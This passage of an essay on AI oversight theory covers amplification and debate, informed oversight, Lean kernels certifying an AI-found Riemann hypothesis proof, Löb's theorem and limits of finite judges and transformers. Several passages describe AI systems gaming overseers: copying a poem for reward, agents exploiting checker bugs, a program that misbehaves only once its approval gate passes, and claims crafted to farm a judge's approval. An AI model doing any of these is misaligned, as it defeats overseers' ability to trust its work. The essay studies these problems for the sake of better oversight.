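The same commenter's main reply was that the complexity classes are an analogy. H stands in for a person, so the first premise amounts to "we can't build machines that solve problems people can't solve", which is much less plausible. On this view, Hubinger's theorems are useful in the way that a convergence proof is useful for a learning algorithm. Nobody expects the idealised conditions to hold, but an algorithm that works under them is a better starting point than one that doesn't. The commenter still found the amplification proofs less convincing than the debate proof, because real amplification won't consist of simulating Turing machines step by step, whereas real debates might well narrow a disagreement to one point.

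Hubinger accepted that arguments about optimal models don't automatically apply to real ones, and concluded that developers also need guarantees that hold for models that aren't optimal.

I think the objection is right about what has been proved.

The induction in the EXP proof works only if every answer is right, and small error rates add up over its steps, as they do in a long argument in a debate. In his post, Christiano also defines a version of HCH that developers could build, in which an algorithm predicts what a person would say after consulting the algorithm's own predictions. He notes that this version can't be more capable than the algorithm. Real models therefore fall short because their computing power and accuracy are limited, and a more expressive overseer would fall short in the same way.

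### Knowing what the system knows

Amplification makes the overseer more capable than the current model, but that isn't enough for good supervision. The Arbital article *Informed oversight* describes how a strong agent that rewards a weaker one for its actions may still fail to encourage the behaviour it wants. For example, the weaker agent might be asked to write an original poem and copy an obscure one instead. The overseer may be the better reader, writer and logician, but it will reward the copy if it has never seen the poem that was copied.

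The overseer therefore has to know what the system knows, at least where this bears on the system's actions. Christiano tried to make this requirement precise in *Towards formalizing universality*. His definition fixes one language, such as English, for all questions and answers, and the overseer's beliefs are the answers it gives in that language. If the language can't express some question, the overseer's answers to related questions may still show something about what it believes. The definition doesn't require a language richer than the system's. The system may not answer questions at all, so Christiano allows any reasonable way of attributing beliefs to it. For example, one can assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its move what it must believe about the position.

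Write $\mathbb{E}^A$ for the overseer's expectations, $\mathbb{E}^C$ for the system's, and $\mathbb{E}$ for those of an onlooker, such as the developer. From the onlooker's point of view, the overseer *dominates* the system if

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^A, \mathbb{E}^C)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}^A[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^A, \mathbb{E}^C)\big]$$

for every bounded quantity X and every suitable fact Φ about the two sets of expectations. Suppose the overseer puts the chance of a break-in at about 20% and the system puts it at about 90%. An onlooker who learns both figures should still expect a chance of about 20%. If the onlooker would move towards 90%, the system seems to know something that the overseer has missed.

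Self-reference is a problem here too, because X may depend on what the overseer or the system believes. Christiano therefore allows Φ to express that an expectation lies strictly between two numbers, but not that it has an exact value. The reflection principle for probabilities avoids the liar paradox with the same restriction.

No single overseer can dominate every possible system, so Christiano asks for a method that produces, for each system, an overseer that dominates it. Such a method is *universal*. Ideally, the overseer would be only slightly more powerful than the system. It could be a whole debate or HCH tree, so the person at the top doesn't need to have all the knowledge personally.

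An overseer might catch up with the system it oversees by checking the rules the system has found. Suppose a system searches for rules that fit its training data and finds that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. An overseer that can see the same data can test this rule. If it starts with a 1% probability for the rule, and the data are 1,000 times as likely if the rule is true, it should raise that probability to about 91%. It can then draw the same conclusions as the system.

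A harder case is a system that predicts what happens in a room by simulating every atom in it, including the atoms of Alice and Bob. To learn what the simulation implies about Alice's plans, the overseer has to work out how facts about atoms correspond to facts about people.

Universality also depends on the onlooker. A debate judged by Alice may be universal from her point of view, but not from that of someone who knows things she doesn't. Christiano considered the definition preliminary, and thought that none of the practical versions of debate or HCH would plausibly be universal without some additional mechanism.

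## Proof checkers that certify AI-written mathematics

An AI system can write out its mathematical reasoning in steps so small that a simple program can check each one. An overseer who judges mathematics can therefore know much less than one who grades poems, who may have to know every poem the system could copy.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with the company's model Claude. It is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Alpöge did not release an ordinary paper with it, explaining that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

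The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
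3. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein, describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the results depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independent checker, nanoda, found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations (definitions, theorems and so on) behind the results. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic, together with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines. Six checkers accepted it in a five-hour run.

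These checks establish that the theorem is proved, but not why it is true. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide to the proof with the help of AI models. The guide's 22 November draft reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other hypotheses and proves none of them outright. Rubinstein could therefore confirm the proof before anyone had turned it into a complete argument readable by people.

### What the kernel does

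In Lean, every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. The kernel is the part of Lean that works out the type of an object from the way it is built. If that type matches the statement, the kernel accepts the proof. The most important rule is

$$\text{if } f : \forall x{:}\alpha.\ \beta \;\text{ and }\; a : \alpha, \;\text{ then }\; f\,a : \beta[x \mapsto a]$$

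The colon means "has the type", and the last expression is β with a in place of x. Suppose f is a proof that n + 0 = n for every natural number n. The kernel checks that 7 is a natural number, substitutes 7 for n, and accepts f 7 as a proof of 7 + 0 = 7. A proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q, so the same rule lets the kernel derive Q from P and "P implies Q".

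A companion rule turns a proof of β for an arbitrary x of type α into a proof of "for every x, β". The kernel can also calculate, so it treats 7 + 0 and 7 as the same number.

The core of the theory is small, with six kinds of expression and thirteen typing rules in Carneiro's *Lean4Lean*. Lean also needs rules for inductive types, such as the natural numbers, which it builds from zero by repeatedly taking the next number. These rules require more bookkeeping.

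The rules refer only to the form of expressions and never to truth, so even the language of arithmetic can define "this object is a proof of that statement". The kernel can check proofs about the zeta function (the subject of the Riemann hypothesis) without any information about the function's purpose. The function's name stands for a definition, which the kernel unfolds when a step requires it.

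The kernel also doesn't search for a proof. Alpöge's work with Claude took months, but nanoda checked the result in under 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The kernel needs no opponent because it checks every step, whereas the judge in a debate checks only the step that the opponent disputes.

### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

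A stronger system becomes necessary if a developer wants a guarantee that everything the checker will ever accept is true, and not just a verdict on one proof.

Let T be a theory that includes Peano arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Write □S for the arithmetical sentence "T proves S". Three facts connect what T proves with what T proves about its own proofs:

1. If T proves S, then T also proves □S, because arithmetic can reproduce the calculation that checks the proof.
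2. T proves that □(S → R) and □S together imply □R.
3. T proves that □S implies □□S.

In 1955 Martin Löb proved that T can prove "□S → S" only if it already proves S. So T cannot vouch in advance for a proof of S that someone might find later. To see why, suppose T proves □S → S. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence B for which T proves

$$B \leftrightarrow (\Box B \rightarrow S)$$

The rest of the argument runs as follows:

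- By the first two facts, T proves that □B implies □(□B → S), and hence that □B and □□B together imply □S. By the third fact, □B already implies □□B. So T proves □B → □S.
- Since T proves □S → S, it also proves □B → S.
- This last sentence is equivalent to B, so T proves B, and therefore also □B.
- From □B and □B → S, T proves S.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when S is "0 = 1". Then "□S → S" means that T does not prove 0 = 1, or in other words that T is consistent. If T proved this, Löb's theorem would imply that T proves 0 = 1. So a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. A proof of consistency inside T would be poor evidence anyway, since an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency.

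T can state every sentence of the form □S → S in its own language. Adding them all as axioms gives a theory that proves more than T but has the same expressive power.

A stronger theory can also prove that a weaker one is consistent. Carneiro (2026) does this in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* for ZF, the standard axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice. The proof uses only two levels of the type hierarchy in Lean's type theory, together with the assumption that every statement is true or false.

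### What the soundness proofs for Lean assume

If Lean is consistent, then by Gödel's theorem any proof of its consistency has to assume something that Lean doesn't prove. Mario Carneiro gave such a proof in 2019. In *inductive types = set theory?*, a chat thread that Huỳnh Trần Khanh started in 2021, Carneiro remarks that every consistency proof invites the question "consistent relative to what assumptions?" He explains that Lean is consistent if and only if ZFC (ZF with the axiom of choice) is consistent with an added axiom, for each whole number n, that there are at least n inaccessible cardinals. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size so large that the sets below it satisfy all the axioms of ZFC among themselves.

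Lean's consistency alone doesn't make its theorems true, since a consistent theory can prove that a program stops when it actually runs forever. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) show that a mathematician who accepts set theory with inaccessible cardinals should accept a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture, because Lean and that set theory prove exactly the same sentences of second-order arithmetic.

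The direction from Lean to set theory uses Carneiro's interpretation of Lean's types as sets. A statement becomes a set that is non-empty exactly when the statement is true, and a proof of the statement becomes a member of that set. So if a statement has a proof in Lean, set theory can prove that its set has a member, and hence that the statement is true.

Bresolin and Mamino describe their set theory as ZFC plus the single axiom that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. That axiom is too strong for the argument, because it implies that ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals is consistent for every n, and therefore that Lean is consistent. Lean cannot prove its own consistency, which is a sentence of arithmetic. The argument does work with a series of separate axioms, one for each n, because any one proof uses only finitely many of them.

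Accepting a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would require less trust in Lean than accepting one of the twin prime conjecture. Jeffrey Lagarias proved in 2002 that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality that a program can test for one whole number after another. It therefore has the same form as "this program never prints a forbidden answer", and a Lean proof of such a claim guarantees its truth as long as Lean is consistent. Someone who doubts that inaccessible cardinals exist can still accept such a proof's conclusion if they believe that assuming these cardinals exist leads to no contradiction.

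All of this concerns Lean's rules, but the programs that apply them can contain mistakes. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar produced a "proof" that the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, is false. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026) recounts that the proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda accepted it too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the resulting worry that AI agents might look for such bugs instead of writing the proofs they were asked for. Breitner had not seen an agent do this without being told to.

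The remedy was to prove that a checker is correct. In October, Lean began to ship with con-leche, a checker written in Lean itself. Claude wrote both the program and its correctness proof under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), the proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot contain a contradiction. The proof assumes that the set theory is consistent, and Lean's official kernel has checked the proof.

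A month later, con-leche was one of the programs that accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so Claude had helped write both the proof and one of its checkers. However, a flaw in con-leche's correctness proof would go unnoticed only if the official kernel also had a bug.

The proof about con-leche doesn't cover the compiler that turns its code into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate the checker into another programming language, Rust, and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The same mistake is unlikely to occur in both compilers.

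Carneiro's own verified checker, Lean4Lean, has taken longer. Lean 4 added features that the 2019 proof did not directly cover. The published paper verifies only parts of the checker, and Carneiro acknowledges a gap in the theory of inductive types. Work on the checker has already exposed a bug in Lean's official kernel. In early December 2026, Breitner mentioned rumours that AI had completed the missing theory, but nobody had published it.

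The kernel accepts axioms without proof. Lean's reference manual warns that Lean cannot check whether new axioms are consistent, and shows how a false one yields a proof that 2 = 5. This is why the checks on the Riemann hypothesis included a list of its axioms, which are the same three that Carneiro's soundness proof covers.

### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They consider an agent that takes an action only after proving, from axioms T, that the action achieves its goal. They ask whether this agent should build a successor that has the same goal, axioms and rule for choosing actions, but a faster computer.

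The agent can't work out in advance what the successor will do, or there would be little point in building the successor. It knows only that the successor will take an action b if T proves "b achieves the goal". To approve the successor, the agent has to get from "T proves that b achieves the goal" to "b achieves the goal", for every b. Each step has the form □S → S. By Löb's theorem, if T proved them all, it would also prove that every action achieves the goal, including bad ones.

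So the agent can't approve a successor it ought to trust as much as itself. It can approve one with weaker axioms if T proves those axioms sound, but that successor can then approve only a still weaker one, and so on. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical workarounds but considered the underlying problem only partly solved.

An overseer who uses the same axioms as an AI system faces this obstacle only when approving the system's proofs before seeing them. If the system must show a proof before each action, the overseer can check it and accept its conclusion, as Lean's kernel does, without a general principle that everything provable from those axioms is true. To approve all the proofs in advance, the overseer must be able to prove more than the system can, and this added strength may come from extra axioms in the same language.

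### Consistency up to a given length

Gödel's theorem concerns proofs of any length, while every real judge and system works with proofs of limited length. Let $\mathrm{Con}_T(n)$ be the sentence "no proof in T of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". If T is consistent, it proves this sentence for each particular n. One such proof rules out every text of up to n symbols, one by one, but its length is exponential in n.

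Pavel Pudlák showed in 1986 that T has much shorter proofs of these sentences, whose length is polynomial in n. The theorem covers theories that have finitely many axioms and can encode finite sequences of the objects they describe. The method also works for Peano arithmetic and ZFC, which have infinitely many axioms that follow a few patterns.

For Peano arithmetic, the method uses truth definitions for sentences of limited complexity. A proof of at most n symbols contains no formula longer than n symbols, so one of these definitions covers every line. Peano arithmetic can then prove that every line is true, so the last line isn't "0 = 1". The truth definition and the consistency proof both grow with n, which is why the separate proofs don't combine into one proof for all n.

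The same reasoning gives a limited version of the principle that, by Löb's theorem, T cannot prove in full. For sentences S of a fixed form, Peano arithmetic proves "if S has a proof of at most n symbols, then S", again with a proof of polynomial length. An agent with these axioms can therefore approve a successor with the same axioms if the successor acts only on proofs of at most n symbols.

This approval has a cost that grows with n. Pudlák also proved that the shortest proof of $\mathrm{Con}_T(n)$ has at least $n^{\varepsilon}$ symbols, for some fixed ε above zero. The 17 million lines of the Riemann proof probably contain hundreds of millions of symbols. Even a polynomial-length proof about all proofs of that size could be far too long to write down. (Pudlák's theorem is also about theories in ordinary first-order logic, so it doesn't apply directly to Lean.)

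### What a checker cannot judge

A kernel confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody else has to judge whether the statement says what people meant. Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

$$\forall\, a\; b\; c\; n : \mathbb{N},\quad n \geq 3 \rightarrow a^n + b^n \neq c^n$$

This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 is a counterexample. This mistake would come to light because a sound kernel would reject any proof of the false statement. A mistake is harder to notice when the formal statement is true but weaker than the intended one. When OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October 2026, 290 of them came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper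 claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the code passed the checker could easily have thought that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was relatively easy to judge. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal version in Mathlib more than a year before the proof. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, the whole claim fits in two of the proof's 175,187 files. People who understand those two files and the Mathlib definitions they use can know what the kernel has confirmed without reading the others.

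The classification of finite simple groups is harder. The company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of it in 2026, but the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. He thought that by far the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's code proved it. A wrong definition of one of those groups would probably have made the statement false. Even stating an open problem formally can be a large task. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, took more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

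A more expressive checker would not settle whether a formal statement matches the intended one, because the intention is not written in any formal language. Whoever judges the match has to know both the mathematics and Lean.

Nobody has formalised most of the claims that AI systems make. For example, before a kernel could check a proof that one transit system design would serve passengers better than another, somebody would have to define "better" and state facts about the city as axioms. The kernel could then confirm that the conclusion follows, but people would still have to find out whether the axioms describe the city correctly.

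## A finite judge and a sentence about that judge

For claims that no kernel can check, developers often use a language model as the judge. Such a judge reads a limited amount of text and makes mistakes, whereas Tarski's theorem is about infinite languages and perfect definitions. Some of the theorem's assumptions still hold for a trained model.

### Which assumptions hold for a trained judge

The assumption that clearly fails is that there are infinitely many sentences. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a judge has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and reads claims of 1,000 tokens. The number of possible inputs is

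$$(10^5)^{1000} = 10^{5000}$$

Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that theorists let a model's input grow without limit, but real models have a fixed maximum, for example 256,000 tokens. That allows about $10^{1{,}280{,}000}$ inputs, a finite number.

Tarski's list formula defines truth for any finite set of sentences, so his theorem doesn't forbid a truth definition for everything this judge could ever read. But the list would be too long to write, since the observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Any model would also be too small to store an arbitrary set of verdicts. A trillion 16-bit weights can take at most $2^{1.6 \times 10^{13}}$ combinations of values, while there are $2^{10^{5000}}$ ways to answer "yes" or "no" to every input.

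For arithmetic, there is a much shorter definition than the list. A sentence of at most 1,000 symbols has fewer than 1,000 quantifiers, so one of the truth definitions for limited complexity covers all such sentences. The argument behind Tarski's theorem still sets a minimum length for such a definition. Suppose a formula with L symbols defined truth for every arithmetical sentence of up to N symbols. If we write numerals efficiently, the diagonal lemma turns the formula's negation into a liar sentence of at most cL symbols, for some constant c. If this sentence had no more than N symbols, the formula would have to classify it correctly, which is impossible. So L must be greater than N/c, but the definition can be in the same language as the sentences it covers.

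The theorem also assumes exact verdicts, since a formula either holds of a sentence or doesn't. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that this computation is deterministic, and that the only randomness comes from the software's random choice of a token. If developers always take the more probable of "yes" and "no", each input has one fixed verdict, though that verdict may be wrong.

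Some claims, such as "this log contains an error message", are either true or false, but others, such as "this holiday plan is good", may be neither. Developers can also let a judge give probabilities, which helps with some self-referential sentences.

Krynicki, Mostowski and Zdanowski (2007) stress in *Finite arithmetics* that Tarski's proof depends on negation. The judge reads English, which has negation, so the proof's assumption holds for that language. A trained model may still accept both a claim and its negation.

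Self-reference took some work in arithmetic, but in English the words "this sentence" are enough. A judge's name also fits easily into a prompt.

### Truth in finite structures

Logicians have studied Tarski's theorem for universes with finitely many objects. In a universe of ten objects, a program can decide every sentence by checking "for every x" and "there is an x" case by case. There are still infinitely many sentences, because one can always join two of them with "and".

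Raatikainen (2000), in *The Concept of Truth in a Finite Universe*, asked whether one can define truth for a language in that same language if the universe is finite. The paper sets up a theory called Truncated Arithmetic, which doesn't specify whether there is a largest number or what it is. If there is one, any sum or product that would exceed it equals it instead. For example, if the largest number is 9, then 7 + 5 = 9.

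For any particular finite universe M, the language of Truncated Arithmetic has a formula $\mathrm{Tr}_M(x)$ that the theory proves of exactly the sentences true in M. The construction relies on a theorem that Yuri Matiyasevich completed in 1970. For every set of numbers that a program can list, the theorem gives a polynomial equation containing n that has a solution exactly when n is in the set. A program can list the sentences true in M, so they have such an equation. Whenever an equation has a solution, Truncated Arithmetic can prove that it does by plugging in the numbers.

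Under this definition, Truncated Arithmetic does not prove every T-sentence. Suppose M has ten objects, and let S be the sentence "there are exactly ten objects". Truncated Arithmetic proves $\mathrm{Tr}_M(\ulcorner S \urcorner)$. If it also proved the T-sentence for S, it would prove that there are exactly ten objects, which it cannot do because it allows universes of every size.

The liar paradox does not arise, because the same sentence has two interpretations. Raatikainen applies the diagonal lemma, which holds for the ordinary infinite series of numbers, to a formula for "false in M". The resulting sentence is true of the infinite series exactly when it is false in M, so it has different truth values under the two interpretations.

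I don't think this fully escapes Tarski's requirement. The definition uses no new words, but it needs more objects than the universe it describes contains. The formula $\mathrm{Tr}_M$ is reliable only when its variables range over all the natural numbers. Raatikainen acknowledges that in a universe that is too small, the formula also holds of some false sentences. For example, both sides of a false equation can reach the largest number and so come out equal.

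For a finite number of truths, Raatikainen returns to the list formula. If a universe is large and has a simple description, its own language can list all the truths up to and including a complete description of it. Raatikainen cites Tarski's explanation that a list never produces the liar because the list formula contains every listed sentence as a part, so neither the formula nor its negation can be on the list.

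Shackel (2018), in *A Simple Theory Containing its Own Truth Predicate*, keeps the T-sentences by using arithmetic modulo n. With n = 12 this is the arithmetic of a clock, where 7 + 8 = 3. The theory has only 12 numbers to name infinitely many sentences, so many sentences must share a name. Shackel first gives each sentence an ordinary Gödel number that is not divisible by 12, then multiplies the numbers of the true sentences by 12. Modulo 12, every true sentence has the name 0 and no false sentence does. The formula "x = 0" therefore defines truth, and the theory proves every T-sentence.

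But whoever assigns the names must first find out which sentences are true. A program can do this, because it can decide them all, but then the program is doing the judging instead of the formula. Shackel also proves that under such a numbering the theory cannot represent the operation that the diagonal lemma needs. A real judge receives claims from people who don't know whether those claims are true, so it can't rely on names that depend on knowing which claims are true.

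Marcin Mostowski proposed a definition of truth for finite structures that may grow. Take the structures {0}, {0, 1}, {0, 1, 2} and so on, each with addition and multiplication cut off at its largest number. A formula Tr defines truth in this sense if, for every sentence S,

$$S \leftrightarrow \mathrm{Tr}(\ulcorner S \urcorner)$$

holds in all sufficiently large structures. A structure that is too small to contain the number of S doesn't count against the formula.

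Krynicki and colleagues state a finite diagonal lemma, which gives a sentence equivalent to "Tr does not hold of this sentence" in all sufficiently large structures. If Tr defined truth, that sentence would be true in any such structure exactly when it was not true. So Tarski's theorem still applies: although truth can be defined for a fixed finite universe, no single formula of arithmetic defines it for all sufficiently large ones.

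In this setting, whether one logic can define truth for another depends on running time. Kołodziejczyk (2004), in *A Finite Model–Theoretical Proof of a Property of Bounded Query Classes*, gives an exact condition for existential second-order logic, which expresses exactly the properties in NP. It can define truth for a logic L exactly when there is a single exponent k such that, for every sentence of L, a machine that can guess can check the sentence on a structure with n objects in about $n^k$ steps. Kołodziejczyk (2004), in *Truth definitions in finite models*, shows that the syntax of L makes no difference, as long as a program can recognise its sentences.

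Existential second-order logic does not meet this condition for its own sentences. Each sentence has an exponent, but the exponents have no upper limit, so no fixed power of n gives enough time to check every sentence. Over the natural numbers, the same kind of logic does define its own truth, as Hintikka's language shows, so the finite case is harder here than the infinite one.

### "This judge rejects this sentence"

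A fixed judge also faces a problem that needs no infinite language and no definition of truth. Let J be any judge that answers "yes" or "no" to every claim, and give J this one:

> J answers "no" to this sentence.

If J answers "yes", the sentence is false, so J has accepted a falsehood. If J answers "no", the sentence is true, so J has rejected a truth.

The argument doesn't depend on how J works, so J could be a small language model, a committee of mathematicians or a machine with a halting oracle. A richer language wouldn't help J either. J may understand the sentence perfectly and have a truth definition that covers it, but its answer still gives the sentence the opposite truth value.

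Unlike the liar, this sentence has an ordinary truth value. It is about an event, and anyone who reads J's answer can tell whether it is true. A second judge, K, could be a very simple program. Given the sentence about J, K looks up J's answer and gives the opposite one. K answers "no" to everything else. K can't multiply or read English, but it is right about the sentence that J gets wrong.

The corresponding sentence for K is "K answers 'no' to this sentence". K answers "no", as it does to nearly everything, and so rejects a true sentence. J can look at K's answer and correctly accept the sentence.

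Each judge is therefore right about a sentence that the other gets wrong, so the argument gives no basis for ranking one above the other. This is the main difference from Tarski's hierarchy, where a metalanguage defines truth for its object language but not the other way round. K has an advantage over J on one sentence because K answers after J and the sentence is not about K. K could even be another copy of the same model, with J's answer pasted into its prompt.

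Putting both judges on a panel doesn't remove the problem, because the panel can be asked about the sentence "no member of this panel answers 'yes' to this sentence". If every member answers "no", the sentence is true and they are all wrong. If some answer "yes", the sentence is false and those members are wrong. Someone outside the panel can read the answers and judge the sentence correctly, but if this person then joins the panel, the same problem arises with a new sentence about the larger panel.

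Answering at random does not help if the sentence is about the answer J is giving at that moment. If it is about a separate run of J on the same text, J can do a little better. Suppose J answers "no" with probability p, independently each time. J is right when the two runs give different answers, which happens with probability

$$2p(1-p)$$

This is at most one half, and it reaches one half when p = 1/2.

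Declining to answer works better. If J gives no verdict here, the sentence is false, since J did not answer "no", but J has asserted nothing false. If J also declines to answer "J does not answer 'yes' to this sentence", that sentence is true, but J can never say so without making it false. A judge that may abstain can avoid errors on such sentences, but it leaves some truths unconfirmed, much as a consistent set of axioms leaves some unproved.

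For most oversight, a mistake about one contrived sentence hardly matters, but it matters more when the judge's decision triggers something. The same argument applies to a candidate program that runs an approval gate on its own code and behaves badly only if approved, and there a mistaken verdict has consequences. Developers can defend against this by preventing the candidate from learning or computing the verdict before it acts.

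The opposite sentence, "J answers 'yes' to this sentence", looks harmless, and either answer to it is correct. But a system rewarded for every true claim J accepts could submit endless claims of this kind, such as "the reviewer will approve this report". J would make no mistakes by approving them but would learn nothing about the reports, and developers who measure only J's error rate would not notice.

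### Predicting a judge without watching it

K's method works only once J has answered. An overseer who must decide in advance whether to rely on J has to predict J's answer. The overseer can run a copy of J, but that takes as long as J does. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns first proved in 1965, implies that no general method is much faster.

The course notes *lecture 5* state the theorem for two time limits r(n) and t(n), where n is the length of the input. Both must be ordinary enough that a machine can calculate the limit within the time it allows. If

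$$\frac{r(n)\,\log r(n)}{t(n)} \to 0$$

as n grows, then some yes-or-no questions can be answered in time proportional to t(n) but not in time proportional to r(n). For example, a machine can answer some questions in $n^3$ steps that no machine can answer in $n^2$ steps, or even in a million times $n^2$ steps.

The proof builds a machine D that contradicts every fast machine. In the version in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, it goes roughly as follows:

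1. The input to D is the code of some machine M, followed by a string of 1s that serves only to make the input longer.
2. D runs M on this same input for as long as the limit t(n) allows. If M finishes, D gives the opposite answer.
3. Suppose a machine M answered all the same questions as D within the smaller limit r(n). Running r(n) steps of another machine takes about r(n) log r(n) steps. With enough 1s in the input, D therefore has time to finish running M.
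4. D then gives the opposite of M's answer, so M doesn't answer all the same questions as D.

The logarithm comes from the overhead of running another machine's code. With a more efficient simulation, the same proof would separate limits that are closer together.

A predictor that can correctly predict the verdict of any judge running in time r(n), on a text containing that judge's own code, needs about as much time as running the judge. Suppose it needed much less. We could then build a judge that uses the predictor to predict its own verdict and then gives the opposite one. This judge would finish within r(n), so the predictor should be right about it, but its prediction is wrong.

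This result is about a method that works for every judge, but a particular judge may be easy to predict. For example, K answers "no" to nearly everything, and a slow judge may spend most of its time on calculations that never affect its answer. The same distinction between all programs and one program limited what Rice's theorem could show about supervisory towers.

The theorem has very little bearing on two judges of equal size. It compares what all machines can do within two time limits that grow at different rates, and two copies of a model with the same time budget have the same limit. It doesn't imply that either copy fails on any particular question. It also ignores constant factors, so it doesn't separate a judge from one that is ten times faster. And it doesn't guarantee that a judge with more time makes better use of it.

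Two equal judges can't both predict each other by simulation, because each would need more time than the other. Prediction by simulation therefore orders judges by running time. An overseer that can wait for the system's answer instead of predicting it doesn't need to rank above the system in that order.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A language model's computation time depends on how much it writes. Most current models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce one token, add that token to the input, and repeat. A transformer that answers immediately makes one pass through those layers. Each token it writes in a chain of thought before answering adds another pass, and later passes can use what earlier ones wrote.

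Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the number of written tokens affects which yes-or-no questions a transformer can answer. For a question of n tokens:

| Tokens written before the answer | What transformers can answer |
|---|---|
| none | only questions in TC⁰ |
| about log n | only questions that a machine can answer with memory proportional to log n |
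| about n | everything that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can answer in one reading, and nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| polynomially many | exactly the questions in P |

TC⁰ is the class of questions that can be answered by circuits of polynomial size with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. The gates may take many inputs and include majority gates, which output 1 if most of their inputs are 1. The result for the case with no written tokens comes from earlier work.

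The positive results come from having a transformer simulate a Turing machine. The transformer writes one token per step, which records what the machine did, including which way its head moved on the tape. To find the symbol under the head, the transformer adds up the past moves to get the current position, then looks for the last step at which the head was there. These results use an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different tokens, and let the numerical precision grow slowly with the length of the text.

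*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) reports that one simplified kind of transformer needs a chain of thought whose number of steps is at least proportional to the length of the input to multiply two numbers or to tell whether a string contains an even number of 1s.

Transformers that may write polynomially many tokens can answer more questions than transformers that write none. In roughly n² steps, a Turing machine can simulate a transformer that writes nothing, and the time hierarchy theorem implies that some questions in P take longer than that. But nobody has proved that any question in P lies outside TC⁰. Most complexity theorists believe that some do, though Kolaitis and Sengupta list this as an open problem.

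Smaller differences in the length of the chain matter too. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, show that if r(n) is at least n and grows in a reasonably regular way, then for every ε above zero

$$\mathrm{CoT}(r(n)) \subsetneq \mathrm{CoT}(r(n)^{1+\varepsilon})$$

Here CoT(r(n)) is the class of questions that transformers can answer after writing a number of tokens proportional to r(n). So transformers can answer some questions with $n^{1.01}$ written tokens that they can't answer with n.

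The usual proof has one machine run another and contradict it. Le and colleagues use a different proof because there is no natural way for one transformer to take another as input and run it. They start from results of Merrill and Sabharwal, which imply that a Turing machine can imitate r written tokens in about $r^3$ steps and that a transformer can imitate r machine steps with r tokens. Together with the time hierarchy theorem, these results show that $r^9$ tokens are more powerful than r tokens. To narrow the gap, Le and colleagues suppose that $r^{1+\varepsilon}$ tokens are no better than r. By adding meaningless symbols to the input, they show that the same would then hold for $r^{1+2\varepsilon}$ tokens, then for $r^{1+4\varepsilon}$, and eventually for $r^9$, which contradicts the earlier result.

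These theorems are about inputs of unlimited length. Our judge has only $10^{5000}$ possible inputs, so a large enough network could store the right answer to each one and give it in a single pass. The theorems therefore don't determine at what length a real model needs to write.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured this with small transformers trained to track an object through a series of rotations. The object has 60 possible orientations, and the model must name the final one. Four-layer models that wrote down the orientation after each rotation were always right, for up to 128 rotations. When filler replaced the written steps, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, close to the 1.7% expected from random guessing.

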